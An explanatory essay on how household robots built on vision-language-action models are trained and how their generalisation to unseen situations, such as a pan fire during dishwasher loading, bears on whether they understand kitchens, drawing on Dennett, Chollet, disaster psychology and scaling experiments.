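# Generalisation to unseen situations as a test of understanding in household robots

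## What household robots are trained on, and what counts as unseen

Household robots do chores such as loading dishwashers, folding laundry and tidying rooms. Current robots learn these chores largely from recorded examples, many of them made by people steering robot arms through the task. Engineers then judge a robot by how well it handles situations that were not in the examples, an ability they call generalisation. Generalisation is also the main evidence in the debate over whether these robots understand what they are doing.

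Suppose a robot has been told to load the dishwasher. While it works, a pan of oil on the hob catches fire, and the robot keeps loading plates. Some people would say it never understood its work, and others that its experience was too narrow. A third group holds that the behaviour alone cannot show whether the robot understood kitchens.

Robots that load dishwashers are close to market. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* describes a $3,555 robot whose maker says an owner can teach it to load a dishwasher by demonstrating the task. The announcement does not establish which items the robot can handle safely or how often a person has to step in. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covers another robot that, according to the company behind it, loads washers, folds towels and chops vegetables.

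### From camera image to movement

In robotics, a policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor data and instructions into movements. Many household policies are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to describe scenes and answer questions about them, and training it further to output robot actions. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describe two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow the process step by step.

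The π0.5 robots have two arms with grippers, a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The policy receives the camera images, the current joint positions and a plain-text instruction, such as "put away the dishes". Humanoid robots may provide more inputs. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, lists head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and whole-body posture. Any of these policies would receive information about a fire mainly through camera images. None of the listed inputs detects the smell of smoke, which might alert a person with their back to the hob.

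The vision-language model encodes the images and text as long lists of numbers. In π0.5 it then does some planning before any arm moves: it writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and predicts movements to fit. Black and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

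Here $o$ is what the robot senses, $\ell$ the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask, $a$ the movements and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the model. The last factor is the planning step. The factor before it is the movement step, which uses the images and the subtask, but not the original instruction, to choose movements. So if the planning step keeps producing "pick up the plate" while the oil burns, the movement step has no other request to work from.

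A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few rounds into an action chunk, a short run of commands for the joints. In π0.7 this network has 860 million parameters and works alongside a vision-language model with 4 billion. It outputs 50 steps at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the π0.7 robots run at 50 steps a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Planning is slower. Figure's *Helix* explicitly divides the work in the same way, between a slow System 2 that handles high-level goals and a fast System 1 that issues actions 200 times a second. Even so, a robot that loads plates for a minute beside a fire has had many chances to change what it is doing, so slow computation is a poor explanation for its failure to respond.

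π0.5 sends its commands straight to simple motor controllers, with no additional trajectory planning or collision detection, so any reaction to flames would have to come from the policy itself.

Not every household robot starts from a vision-language model. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained its newer system, Helix 2.5, from random starting values on Index, the company's own dataset of human behaviour. Its predecessor started from a vision-language model. This matters for the burning pan, because a model trained on a large part of the web has been trained on a great deal of text about kitchen fires, and a robot that doesn't start from such a model may not have that background.

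### The examples and the objective

Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* describes two main sources of robot experience. One is teleoperation, in which people control robot arms, often through virtual reality, while a computer records examples of good behaviour. The other is simulation, which is thousands of times faster but leaves out much of the friction, squashiness and odd lighting of real rooms. Figure trained one layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation.

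For π0.5, Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and captioned pictures and questions about images from the web. A second phase specialised the model for housework, using robot action data only from successful episodes below a set length. This filter would probably remove any recording in which the operator broke off to deal with something else. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues also kept failed and clumsy episodes, labelled each for speed, quality and mistakes, and then prompted the finished model for top quality and no mistakes. They also used first-person video of people at work. Figure uses such video too, and its *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership to gather it with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units.

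What does a policy learn from all this? The basic method is imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in the demonstrations. Black and colleagues give the usual objective for a VLA:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell) \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

To see how it works, take one moment $t$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The recording contains what the robot sensed, the instruction, and the movements $a_{t:t+H}$ that the demonstrator made next. The policy assigned those movements some probability. Take its logarithm, average over the dataset, and adjust $\theta$ to push the average up. (π0.7 adds more context to the instruction, and its action expert optimises an approximation to this quantity.)

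The objective rewards a policy for assigning high probability to what the demonstrator did. The logarithm penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty is about 0.7 when the policy gives the demonstrated movement a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it gives it one hundredth. The average penalty is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often the demonstrators made each choice. If they put a certain kind of bowl in the upper rack nine times out of ten, the ideal policy gives the upper rack a probability of 0.9.

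The formula has no term for clean dishes, safety or the consequences of a movement. Demonstrators had purposes, and a policy may learn a good deal about them if that helps it predict the demonstrators' movements. But two policies that differ only in whether they would leave the rack on seeing flames get the same score on a dataset without flames.

A general model may be fine-tuned, or trained further for one application. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service the company offers that lets developers upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models. A robot in a particular kitchen may therefore have been trained first on very broad data and then on a much narrower set.

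### What "out-of-distribution" means

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, write it as $P_{\text{train}}$ and the distribution the robot meets afterwards as $P_{\text{test}}$. They call the test data out-of-distribution when the two differ, but say that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term.

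Familiar things can be out-of-distribution when they appear in an unfamiliar combination. Sinha and colleagues imagine a home robot that has learned to recognise cooking items partly by their background, since pans usually appear in kitchens, and so fails to recognise a pan on a sofa. They also note that even if $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are the same, a model may do badly on rare inputs, because a finite set of examples may hardly represent them. A kitchen fire could be missing from the training data because the data come only from staged rooms where nothing ever burns, or because they come from ordinary homes that do have fires, but none happened during the recording. The robot is equally unprepared in both cases, so it makes sense to let "out-of-distribution" cover both situations that the training distribution does not contain and those that it hardly ever produces.

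### Five kinds of novelty in a kitchen

To call a test situation unseen is to say very little until one knows which part of it was new. At least five things can be:

- A new home: the robot has loaded dishwashers in a hundred kitchens, and this one has its dishwasher on the other side of the sink.
- A new object: there is a colander in the sink, and no colander appeared in the examples.
- A new combination of known skills: the robot has learned to take food from the fridge to the microwave, and someone now asks it to take food from the microwave back to the fridge.
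- A new task: someone asks a robot that has only cleared and wiped to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer.
- An event that changes the goal: the pan catches fire, and loading the dishwasher stops being the right thing to do.

Researchers do not classify unseen situations in a uniform way. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", with each team testing its own kinds of generalisation in its own settings. *Towards Generalizable Zero-Shot Manipulation via Translating Human Interaction Plans* (2023) uses a scale that runs from seen objects in new positions, through new instances of an object, to "strong" generalisation, which covers both unseen categories of object and unseen skills. Successfully handling a colander for the first time and successfully pouring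 for the first time would therefore receive the same grade. Black and colleagues likewise measure performance on new instances of a familiar category (another mug, say) separately from performance on object categories that were absent from training.

New tasks are the hardest kind of novelty to verify. The air fryer task comes from the tests of π0.7. Ai and colleagues say their robot data held no episode of it, although similar appliances had appeared in human video and outside datasets. They also acknowledge that the breadth of their data makes it difficult to quantify how novel a test instruction is. Some "new" tasks may be closer to new combinations.

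Success on unseen material is usually called zero-shot, which means that the robot had no training data from the test setting. In practice the claim mostly concerns homes and objects. Even testing in new homes is fairly recent. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, it wrote that researchers were evaluating recent VLAs in environments that closely matched training. Figure's tests of Helix 2.5, published in September 2026, took place in 30 homes from which the company had collected no data. According to Infobae, none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the data for the specific tasks either. The three tasks, tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, were familiar, and the robots had been trained on them elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The 56% success rate is a company figure without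 independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes. Taken at face value, it is evidence of generalisation to new homes and objects. Figure also counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so a robot that stopped folding towels to deal with a fire would have failed.

That oddity is built into the normal way of defining a task. Gao and colleagues define a task as a range of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that marks each episode 1 or 0. They call a change visual if it alters the starting images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. A higher worktop is visual and behavioural, since the expert has to reach further. The fire can fall outside all three categories. It breaks out mid-episode, so the starting images and the instruction stay the same. They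 define an expert as anyone who achieves success as measured by the success function, so if that function depends only on whether the plates are in the rack, someone who keeps loading beside the flames still counts as an expert. The scheme works well for single changes to short tasks, which is what Gao and colleagues designed it for.

When the home, object, combination or task is new, the robot can still take its goal from the instruction it was given. In an emergency (a rare event that threatens harm and changes what the robot should do), it can't rely on that instruction, and there may be nobody in the room to give a new one.

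### Success, its causes and understanding

Observers can tell whether the robot responds successfully to the burning pan, provided someone has decided beforehand what counts as success, such as stopping, raising the alarm and perhaps switching off the hob.

The same behaviour can have several causes, so it is hard to tell why a robot succeeded or failed. A robot that keeps loading plates despite flames on the hob may have had no camera pointing at them. Or its vision-language model may have been able to describe the flames if prompted, while the planning step kept selecting plates. It may also have learned nothing about fire. A robot that stops is just as hard to interpret, because an engineer may have written a rule that halts the arms at any sudden orange flicker, including candles on a birthday cake.

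Further trials can help decide whether the behaviour and its cause together amount to understanding, but only once it is clear what the trials are meant to show. Two engineers could watch the same robot, agree that it saw the flames and on why it reached for another plate, and still disagree about whether it had understood the kitchen a minute earlier, when everything was going well.

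## The view that failing in an emergency shows a lack of understanding

One of those engineers might say that the robot never understood the kitchen, and that the fire only brought this to light. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands a kitchen can act sensibly when something happens there that they have never met before.
2. A robot that has trained only on routine chores cannot.
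3. So a robot that has trained only on routine chores does not understand kitchens, even on days when it loads the dishwasher perfectly.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Engineers can test premise 2 directly, and robots that fumble a familiar task after a small change to the scene already give it some support. Premise 1 is harder to test because it partly concerns what "understand" means, but some of it can be tested. Most people would say ordinary adults understand kitchens, so if premise 1 is true, ordinary adults will behave sensibly in their first fire.

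René Descartes made a version of this argument in 1637, which Chollet (2019) quotes in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Descartes conceded that machines might do some things as well as people do, or better, but thought they would inevitably fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that they were acting "not through understanding, but only from the disposition of their organs". On his view, then, if a robot failed to deal with a burning pan, even a thousand earlier successes with loads of plates would not be evidence of understanding.

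### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The first robot's designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about the turning of the wheels. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts implications by relevance and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

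Dennett calls the difficulty that defeats these robots the frame problem. The name comes from a narrower puzzle about systems that plan by logical deduction, which need sentences describing what each action changes and what it leaves alone. One of Dennett's examples is that if x is blue before it is moved onto y, then x is blue afterwards. The designer needs similar sentences about blueness for picking x up and for giving x away, and a similar set for every other property. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, the system needs 10,000 sentences, nearly all of which say that an action leaves a property unchanged. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be shorter, but it is false if the robot can paint.

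Some researchers tried the shortcut of assuming that an action changes only what its definition mentions, which is the general form of R1's mistake. If someone carries a plate of turkey to the table, and the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the system's model of the world still has the turkey in the kitchen.

Dennett is more interested in the broader problem of how an agent that knows a great deal can find the relevant knowledge in time, without first inspecting everything irrelevant. More knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. He points out that the robot still has to find that number among all the others. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he writes, unless its design lets it find the right facts at the right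 moment.

Only part of this carries over to a robot with a learned policy. A vision-language-action model doesn't plan by searching a list of sentences, so the narrow puzzle doesn't arise. R2D1's paralysis is also unlikely, because the policy produces new movements two or three times a second whatever is happening. R1 is a closer match for the robot at the dishwasher, since both carry out a reasonable plan while a fact that should have stopped them has no effect on what they do.

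Dennett also comes close to stating premise 1. Using the example of making himself a midnight snack, he says that we assure ourselves of an agent's intelligence by asking what it would have done if things had been different, for instance if the turkey had been poisoned, the beer explosive or the plate dirty. An agent that would have done the same thing regardless is like the Sphex wasp, which keeps repeating its routine for checking its burrow. The pan fire is an actual case of such a change in circumstances.

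Dennett applies the same standard to a family of AI systems that relied on stored stereotypes of common situations, which the AI researcher Roger Schank called scripts. These systems did well when events followed the stereotype. When events departed from it, they could not recover, and Dennett compares their behaviour to that of insects misled by their instincts. People use stereotypes too, but in his view "we have a deeper understanding to fall back on". A sceptic about household robots can argue that imitation learning produces the same sort of scripts, except that the robot learns them from recordings instead of having a programmer write them, and that its failure in the fire shows it has no deeper understanding to fall back on.

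This view goes further than Dennett did. He expected scripted systems to stay insect-like until they could learn a good deal from their errors without a designer's help, which leaves open what happens afterwards. He also regarded the frame problem as a puzzle about how anyone thinks, including people, and he objected to critics who used it to declare that AI had failed.

One of the critics he had in mind was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus drew on Heidegger to argue that the frame problem is partly of researchers' own making. They assume that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour, so they must explain how an agent picks out the relevant ones. If Dreyfus is right, giving a robot a longer list of facts about oil and flames would not help it much. It's less clear what his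 argument implies for a learned policy, which may or may not rely on the assumption he attacked. Nobody writes a list of facts into a learned policy, but engineers still describe the numbers inside it as encoding the scene.

### What today's sceptics are sceptical about

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is probably the best-known critic of current humanoid robots. He has called the idea of humanoids as catch-all assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His reasons mostly concern hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that videos may show a human-like robot hand doing one particular task, but that such hands do not generalise at all well beyond it.

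Brooks endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of limitations of imitation learning from teleoperated activities. Each activity lasts 10 to 30 seconds and is recorded hundreds of times. The operators get no good information about forces at the robot's wrists, and they can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Robot hands have nothing close to the human sense of touch, and Holson guesses from videos that their precision is 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can still handle towels and T-shirts despite these limitations.

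Some of that may already be a little dated. Figure's Helix 02 takes input from fingertip touch sensors, and the company's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes came a year after Brooks's essay. But one of the three tasks in those trials was folding towels, which Holson picked out as forgiving.

Brooks's criticism supports premise 2, but not in a way that helps the conclusion. If a robot can't put a lid on a burning pan because it can't feel the lid, the failure comes from its hand. A person in thick oven gloves might drop the lid as well, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the fire. Better evidence of a lack of understanding would be a failure to respond in ways that need no dexterity, such as putting down the plate, backing away from the hob or sounding an alarm.

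Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical for another reason. Scientific American quotes his estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models have trained on. He was talking about the amount of data, not about emergencies. Taken by itself, his estimate fits the view that the robot's experience was too narrow better than the view that it never understood, because more data can fix a shortage. But hardly any of what a four-year-old has seen is kitchen fires. If a child still backs away from the flames, the amount it has seen can't be the whole explanation. The child's response must also depend on what it gets out of its experience, which is the quantity Chollet tries to define.

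### Chollet on bought skill

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and counts only the efficiency as intelligence. People tend to confuse the two because they go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. That inference doesn't hold for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its engineers had done the learning and it could do nothing except play chess.

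Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill either by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. He explains the second method with a very simple learner, a lookup table that stores each situation it has met together with the right action. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. How far this generalises depends entirely on the rule for measuring similarity, which extra data does not improve. Yet with enough stored situations the table can master any video game, because nearly everything that comes up is close to something already in it.

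A robot could run the dishwasher using a table of stored scenes, each paired with an action. If the camera shows flames above a pan and the table includes no fires, the closest match might be a pan under a bright lamp, for which the stored action is to pick up the next plate. If the company then stages 5,000 pan fires, records what a person does in each, and adds them to the table, the robot will respond well to the next pan fire. But it will be no better than before at deciding what to do about a fridge leaking onto an extension lead.

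In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep-learning models were much like this table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

He distinguishes four degrees of generalisation, which are easy to illustrate in a kitchen:

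- **None.** The system faces no uncertainty. A program that has worked through every possible game of noughts and crosses is Chollet's example, and a dishwasher's own wash cycle would do as well.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new cases from a known range, such as a familiar kind of plate lying at an angle that no recording contained.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system copes with a wide category of tasks and surroundings without further human help, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test he credits to Wozniak.
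- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples apart from humans and possibly other intelligent species.

A robot that responded sensibly to its first pan fire would show some broad generalisation. Chollet wrote that arguably no AI system had reached that level. Figure's home trials have since come nearer to the coffee test, though only with chores the robots had already learned.

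Most researchers measure what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations that are new to the system. He cares more about developer-aware generalisation, where the situation is also new to the developer. Otherwise an engineer can foresee the problem and write in the solution, and the system is credited with the engineer's work.

His formula for intelligence includes this requirement. It relies on a quantity $H(s)$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $s$. Likewise, $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it receives $r$ as input, so it measures how much of $s$ is missing from $r$. Let $\mathit{Sol}$ be the shortest program that does a task well enough, $\mathit{Train}$ the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations, and $S_0$ the system as it left its developers, before training. Then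 the generalisation difficulty of the task is

$$GD = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{Train}, S_0)}{H(\mathit{Sol})}$$

This is the share of the solution that one would still have to supply to someone who already had both the best routine behaviour and everything the developers built in. Chollet defines the system's priors $P$ as the share of the solution that $S_0$ already contains, and its experience $E$ as the share that training provides, adding up the relevant and new information at each step. Simplifying his notation slightly, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

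$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value we attach to reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. The fraction is the part relevant to the fire. A system scores highly if it reaches the required skill on a task that demands a lot of generalisation, with little prior knowledge and experience.

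Suppose the shortest adequate program for kitchen work is 1,000 bits long, and 300 of those bits deal with fires. Suppose also that three robots all respond well when a pan catches fire.

| How the robot came to handle the fire | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote a fire rule into it | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The company staged thousands of fires for its training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
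| It had no fire rule and no fires in training | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

An observer in the kitchen would see the same behaviour three times. On Chollet's measure only the robot in the last row earns anything for it, since the others had the fire response paid for in advance. (Nobody can fill in such a table for a real robot, because no general method exists for computing $H$.)

This account helps the sceptic by explaining why a thousand successful loads might be such weak evidence of understanding, but it also raises three problems for the argument. The first is the choice of test. Every robotics engineer knows that pans catch fire, so a robot may handle a pan fire only because its developer prepared it for one. An event that nobody had thought of would be more informative, such as a jar of fermenting cabbage bursting over a phone charger.

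A single fire tests only one skill. Chollet argues that success at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, and by the same reasoning, failure at a single task doesn't show a lack of it. Applying his measure would mean showing the robot one or two fires, then testing it on a different kind of hazard. A robot that failed at first but improved sharply after one example would score well.

The third difficulty is that the conclusion in step 3 is all or nothing, whereas Chollet explicitly treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, tied to a particular range of tasks.

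He also defines intelligence rather than understanding, and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue responding to him, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it. I think it is uncontroversial that learning quickly is likewise a good sign of understanding but may not be all there is to it.

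### How people behave in fires and sudden disasters

Some ordinary adults do nothing in their first fire, although Premise 1 implies that they would act sensibly, since they surely understand kitchens. In *Survival psychology*, the psychologist John Leach (2011) describes a 1985 engine fire on a Boeing 737 at Manchester airport that killed 55 people. Some passengers sat still in their seats until the smoke and fumes reached them. The official inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform found that many people had apparently made no attempt to leave the accommodation block.

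A widely repeated estimate from his research is that about 75% of people in a life-threatening situation are too bewildered to think clearly, about 15% stay calm enough to make decisions that could save them, and the other 10% make matters worse. He based this on several decades of studying what survivors and victims did in dozens of disasters. This extensive evidence would hardly include small emergencies that someone dealt with at home, such as a pan fire smothered with a lid.

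Studies of more ordinary fires show people responding better. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, reports a survey by P. G. Wood of more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 building fires, just over half of them in houses. They mostly got themselves or others out, fought the fire, or warned people and called the fire brigade. About 5% did something that increased their risk. Jarrett (2013), in *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people's behaviour in emergencies*, lists the belief that catastrophe stuns most survivors into helplessness as a myth.

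The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Wood could not question anyone who had died, so his survey misses some of the worst responses, while a collection of disasters over-represents them. They may also cover different moments. Leach finds freezing most common in the sudden first phase of an event, and someone who froze for ten seconds and then called the fire brigade could count in Wood's survey as having acted sensibly. Wood's figures are probably the better guide to a kitchen fire, and they suggest that premise 1 is true of most adults most of the time.

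The exceptions still matter because they include people whose understanding is not in doubt. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, comedians continued their act after someone announced that the building was on fire. They behaved much like the robot with the plates, though they clearly knew what a fire was.

Expertise does not guarantee a sensible response either. Leach mentions a parachutist with over 2,300 recorded jumps who died after his main canopy failed, in a type of accident known as "no pull", in which the jumper never opens the reserve. Leach and a colleague tested the working memory of novice and experienced parachutists shortly before a jump, and found it equally impaired in both groups. He suggests that the mind has one system for routine actions, which the surroundings can trigger, and a supervisory system for everything else. On this account, threat disables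 the supervisory system, and although the jumper has the reserve drill stored in memory, nothing in the surroundings triggers it. *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (Leach, 2005) proposes that a shortage of time inhibits the supervisory system.

Industrial workers can make the opposite mistake. Bell, Raza and Brockington (2020), in *Behaviour in emergencies on COMAH sites*, describe an inspection of a British chemical site during which a toxic-release alarm and then an explosion came from a neighbouring plant. All but two of the employees ran towards it. Bell and colleagues also interviewed seven inspectors who had investigated ten dangerous incidents and judged the response poor in five. Workers who had seen what went wrong tended to respond well, while those who had to guess often walked into danger. Ten cases is a small sample, and bad responses were more likely to be recorded. Some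 of the workers who responded poorly were trying to rescue a colleague, and in one case managers held off using the emergency stop because they understood the plant well enough to know that a shutdown would be expensive.

*Far from the madding crowd*, in the safety trade publication SHP, names regular practice and fire wardens who know the building as two marks of well-managed emergencies. This fits Leach's theory, since practice could tie the right action to the sound of the alarm, so that the action no longer depends on the supervisory system. However, Bell and her co-authors note that many people ignore a real alarm because they take it for another drill. In Chollet's terms, drills produce skill through experience, so drilled office workers who file out calmly show skill at leaving that building. It would be inconsistent to treat this as proof of understanding in people while dismissing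 a robot's rehearsed response to a fire.

### Grasping the danger without acting, and acting on hearsay

A defender of premise 1 can reply that freezing is a failure to act on what one understands. Leach quotes a man who was on a Boeing 747 when hijackers seized it. For about two seconds he did not duck, shout or run, and the only thought he could recall was "How extraordinary – that man has a gun". He understood the essential fact about his situation but could not act on it.

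The reply is a good one, but it changes the premise to say that anyone who understands a kitchen can act sensibly in a new event if they notice it, have enough information, have the means to respond and are not overwhelmed. The argument against the robot then needs the same conditions. Fear doesn't shrink a robot's working memory, but the robot could fail for other reasons, such as a badly aimed camera, a hand that can't manage the lid, or a planning step that keeps choosing plates although another part of the model has detected the flames. Until engineers have ruled these out, the robot could be in something like the hostage's position. They would also need evidence of understanding from a source other than the robot's movements, as the man's own account provided for him.

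The words "never met before" are another weak point in Premise 1. Adults who do the right thing in their first kitchen fire have usually heard about kitchen fires. A good cook who has never been told that water makes burning oil erupt may well reach for the tap. Dennett's account allows for this. He suggests that people avoid painting themselves into corners partly because they remember stories about fools who did, and that the difficult part is remembering the right story at the right time.

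Auf der Heide gives an example from the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground. A passenger noticed her eyes twitching and everything turning yellow, and concluded that it had to be sarin. She had never been near the gas before, but she read the newspaper thoroughly every day for her job and had come across the term "pupil contractions" in reports of an earlier incident at Matsumoto. She said she was extremely calm. She helped two other victims to the station office, and when no ambulance came, they walked to a hospital with a station attendant.

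The human standard is therefore lower than premise 1 suggests, since it allows for warnings, stories and newspapers. But it is also very demanding, because the passenger needed only a couple of words in a news report to recognise the symptom in her own body and act on it. A robot that learned only from recordings of chores has had no such warning, and it resembles a person who has never heard that oil burns. A robot built on a vision-language model, however, was trained on far more text about kitchen fires than the passenger can have read about sarin. If it goes on loading plates during a fire, its makers can't excuse the failure by saying it had no information about fires.

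## The view that understanding grows with varied experience

The robot's makers can offer a different excuse, that its experience of acting in kitchens has been too narrow. It may have been trained on plenty of text about fires, but in the recordings of people loading dishwashers, the right thing to do was nearly always to keep loading. On this view, the robot already understands something about kitchens and will understand more as its experience becomes more varied.

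Companies that build general robot models hold roughly this position. Black and colleagues point out that a person in an unfamiliar kitchen draws on direct experience, insights from other tasks, and facts they have heard or read. They propose that robots combine sources of experience in a similar way. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), calls the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics.

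On this view, robots generalise more widely as their training covers more homes, objects, tasks and sources of data. Proponents predict that this will eventually extend to emergencies, because an emergency is mostly a new combination of familiar parts. A robot facing its first pan fire may already have learned from captioned pictures what flames look like, and from its chores how to put down a plate, back away from a worktop and turn a knob. The only new part is combining them. The companies' published trials are much more relevant to the claim about varied training than to the prediction about emergencies.

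Daniel Dennett, who invented the robots with the bomb, later gave a philosophical version of this position. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he considers a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that doctors make people better without knowing that they need a qualification. Dennett thinks she sort of understands her own sentence and will understand it better as she learns more, and that it is a mistake to look for the moment when she starts to understand it. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues more generally that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences that involve no comprehension themselves.

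If the same is true of kitchens, the fire example is weaker evidence than the sceptic thought. Dennett's test for intelligence was to ask what an agent would have done if the turkey had been poisoned or the plate dirty. On the graded view, there are many such questions, and a robot can get some of them right. A robot that copes with dirty plates and unfamiliar worktops but not with flames would then partly understand kitchens, whereas the argument from emergencies implies that it doesn't understand them at all.

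If every failure just means that the robot needs more varied experience, then no failure can count against this view. To be worth holding, the view has to predict how performance changes as variety increases, which engineers can measure.

### Why another kitchen helps

Suppose a robot learns to load a dishwasher from recordings made in a single kitchen, where the dishwasher is to the left of the sink. Two rules predict the demonstrator's movements equally well. One is to carry the plate to the left of the sink, and the other is to carry it to the open machine with racks inside. Imitation learning trains the robot to predict the demonstrator's movements, so it does not favour the rule about racks.

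If we add recordings from a second kitchen, where the dishwasher is on the right, a policy that ignores everything in the room can do no better than give each side a probability of one half, at an average penalty of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. A policy that looks for the racks can give the correct side a probability close to 1, at a penalty close to zero. Training therefore pushes the policy to look for the racks.

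The robot's policy could also memorise the rooms, for instance by going left when the tiles are blue and right when they are white. Two kitchens are not enough to rule this out. But memorising takes a separate association for every kitchen in the data, and none of them helps in the next kitchen, while the rule about racks stays the same however many kitchens there are.

If a share $p$ of all homes has some feature that is irrelevant to the task, and the engineers pick $n$ training homes at random, the chance that every one of them has it is $p^n$. When they all have it, a policy can rely on the feature throughout training without making errors as a result. The chance of this falls as more homes are added, and it falls faster for rarer features.

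| Share of homes with the feature | 3 training homes | 12 training homes | 104 training homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 73% | 28% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% | 35% |

So a modest number of homes is enough to rule out common coincidences, such as the side the dishwasher is on. Features that nearly all homes share are much harder to rule out. If a feature is found in 99% of homes, there is about a one in three chance that all the homes in a 104-home sample have it.

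### From three locations to 104

The numbers of homes in that table come from an experiment by Black and colleagues, who trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They set the length of training so that each version was trained on the same number of distinct examples. Data from more homes usually means more data, so without this control nobody could tell whether a robot had improved because of the variety or the amount.

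They tested every version in mock homes that were absent from training, on four chores that involved dishes, drawers, laundry and beds. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. They also trained a comparison model on data from the test homes. On these four chores, the version trained in 104 other locations did about as well as the comparison model, although it had no data from the test homes.

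Data from the 104 locations was not enough to achieve this alone. Two further models were trained only on data from mobile robots, without the other sources, such as recordings from other kinds of robot. One used data from the 104 locations and the other used data from the test homes. Both did significantly worse than the model trained with the full recipe, so even data from the test homes could not make up for the missing sources.

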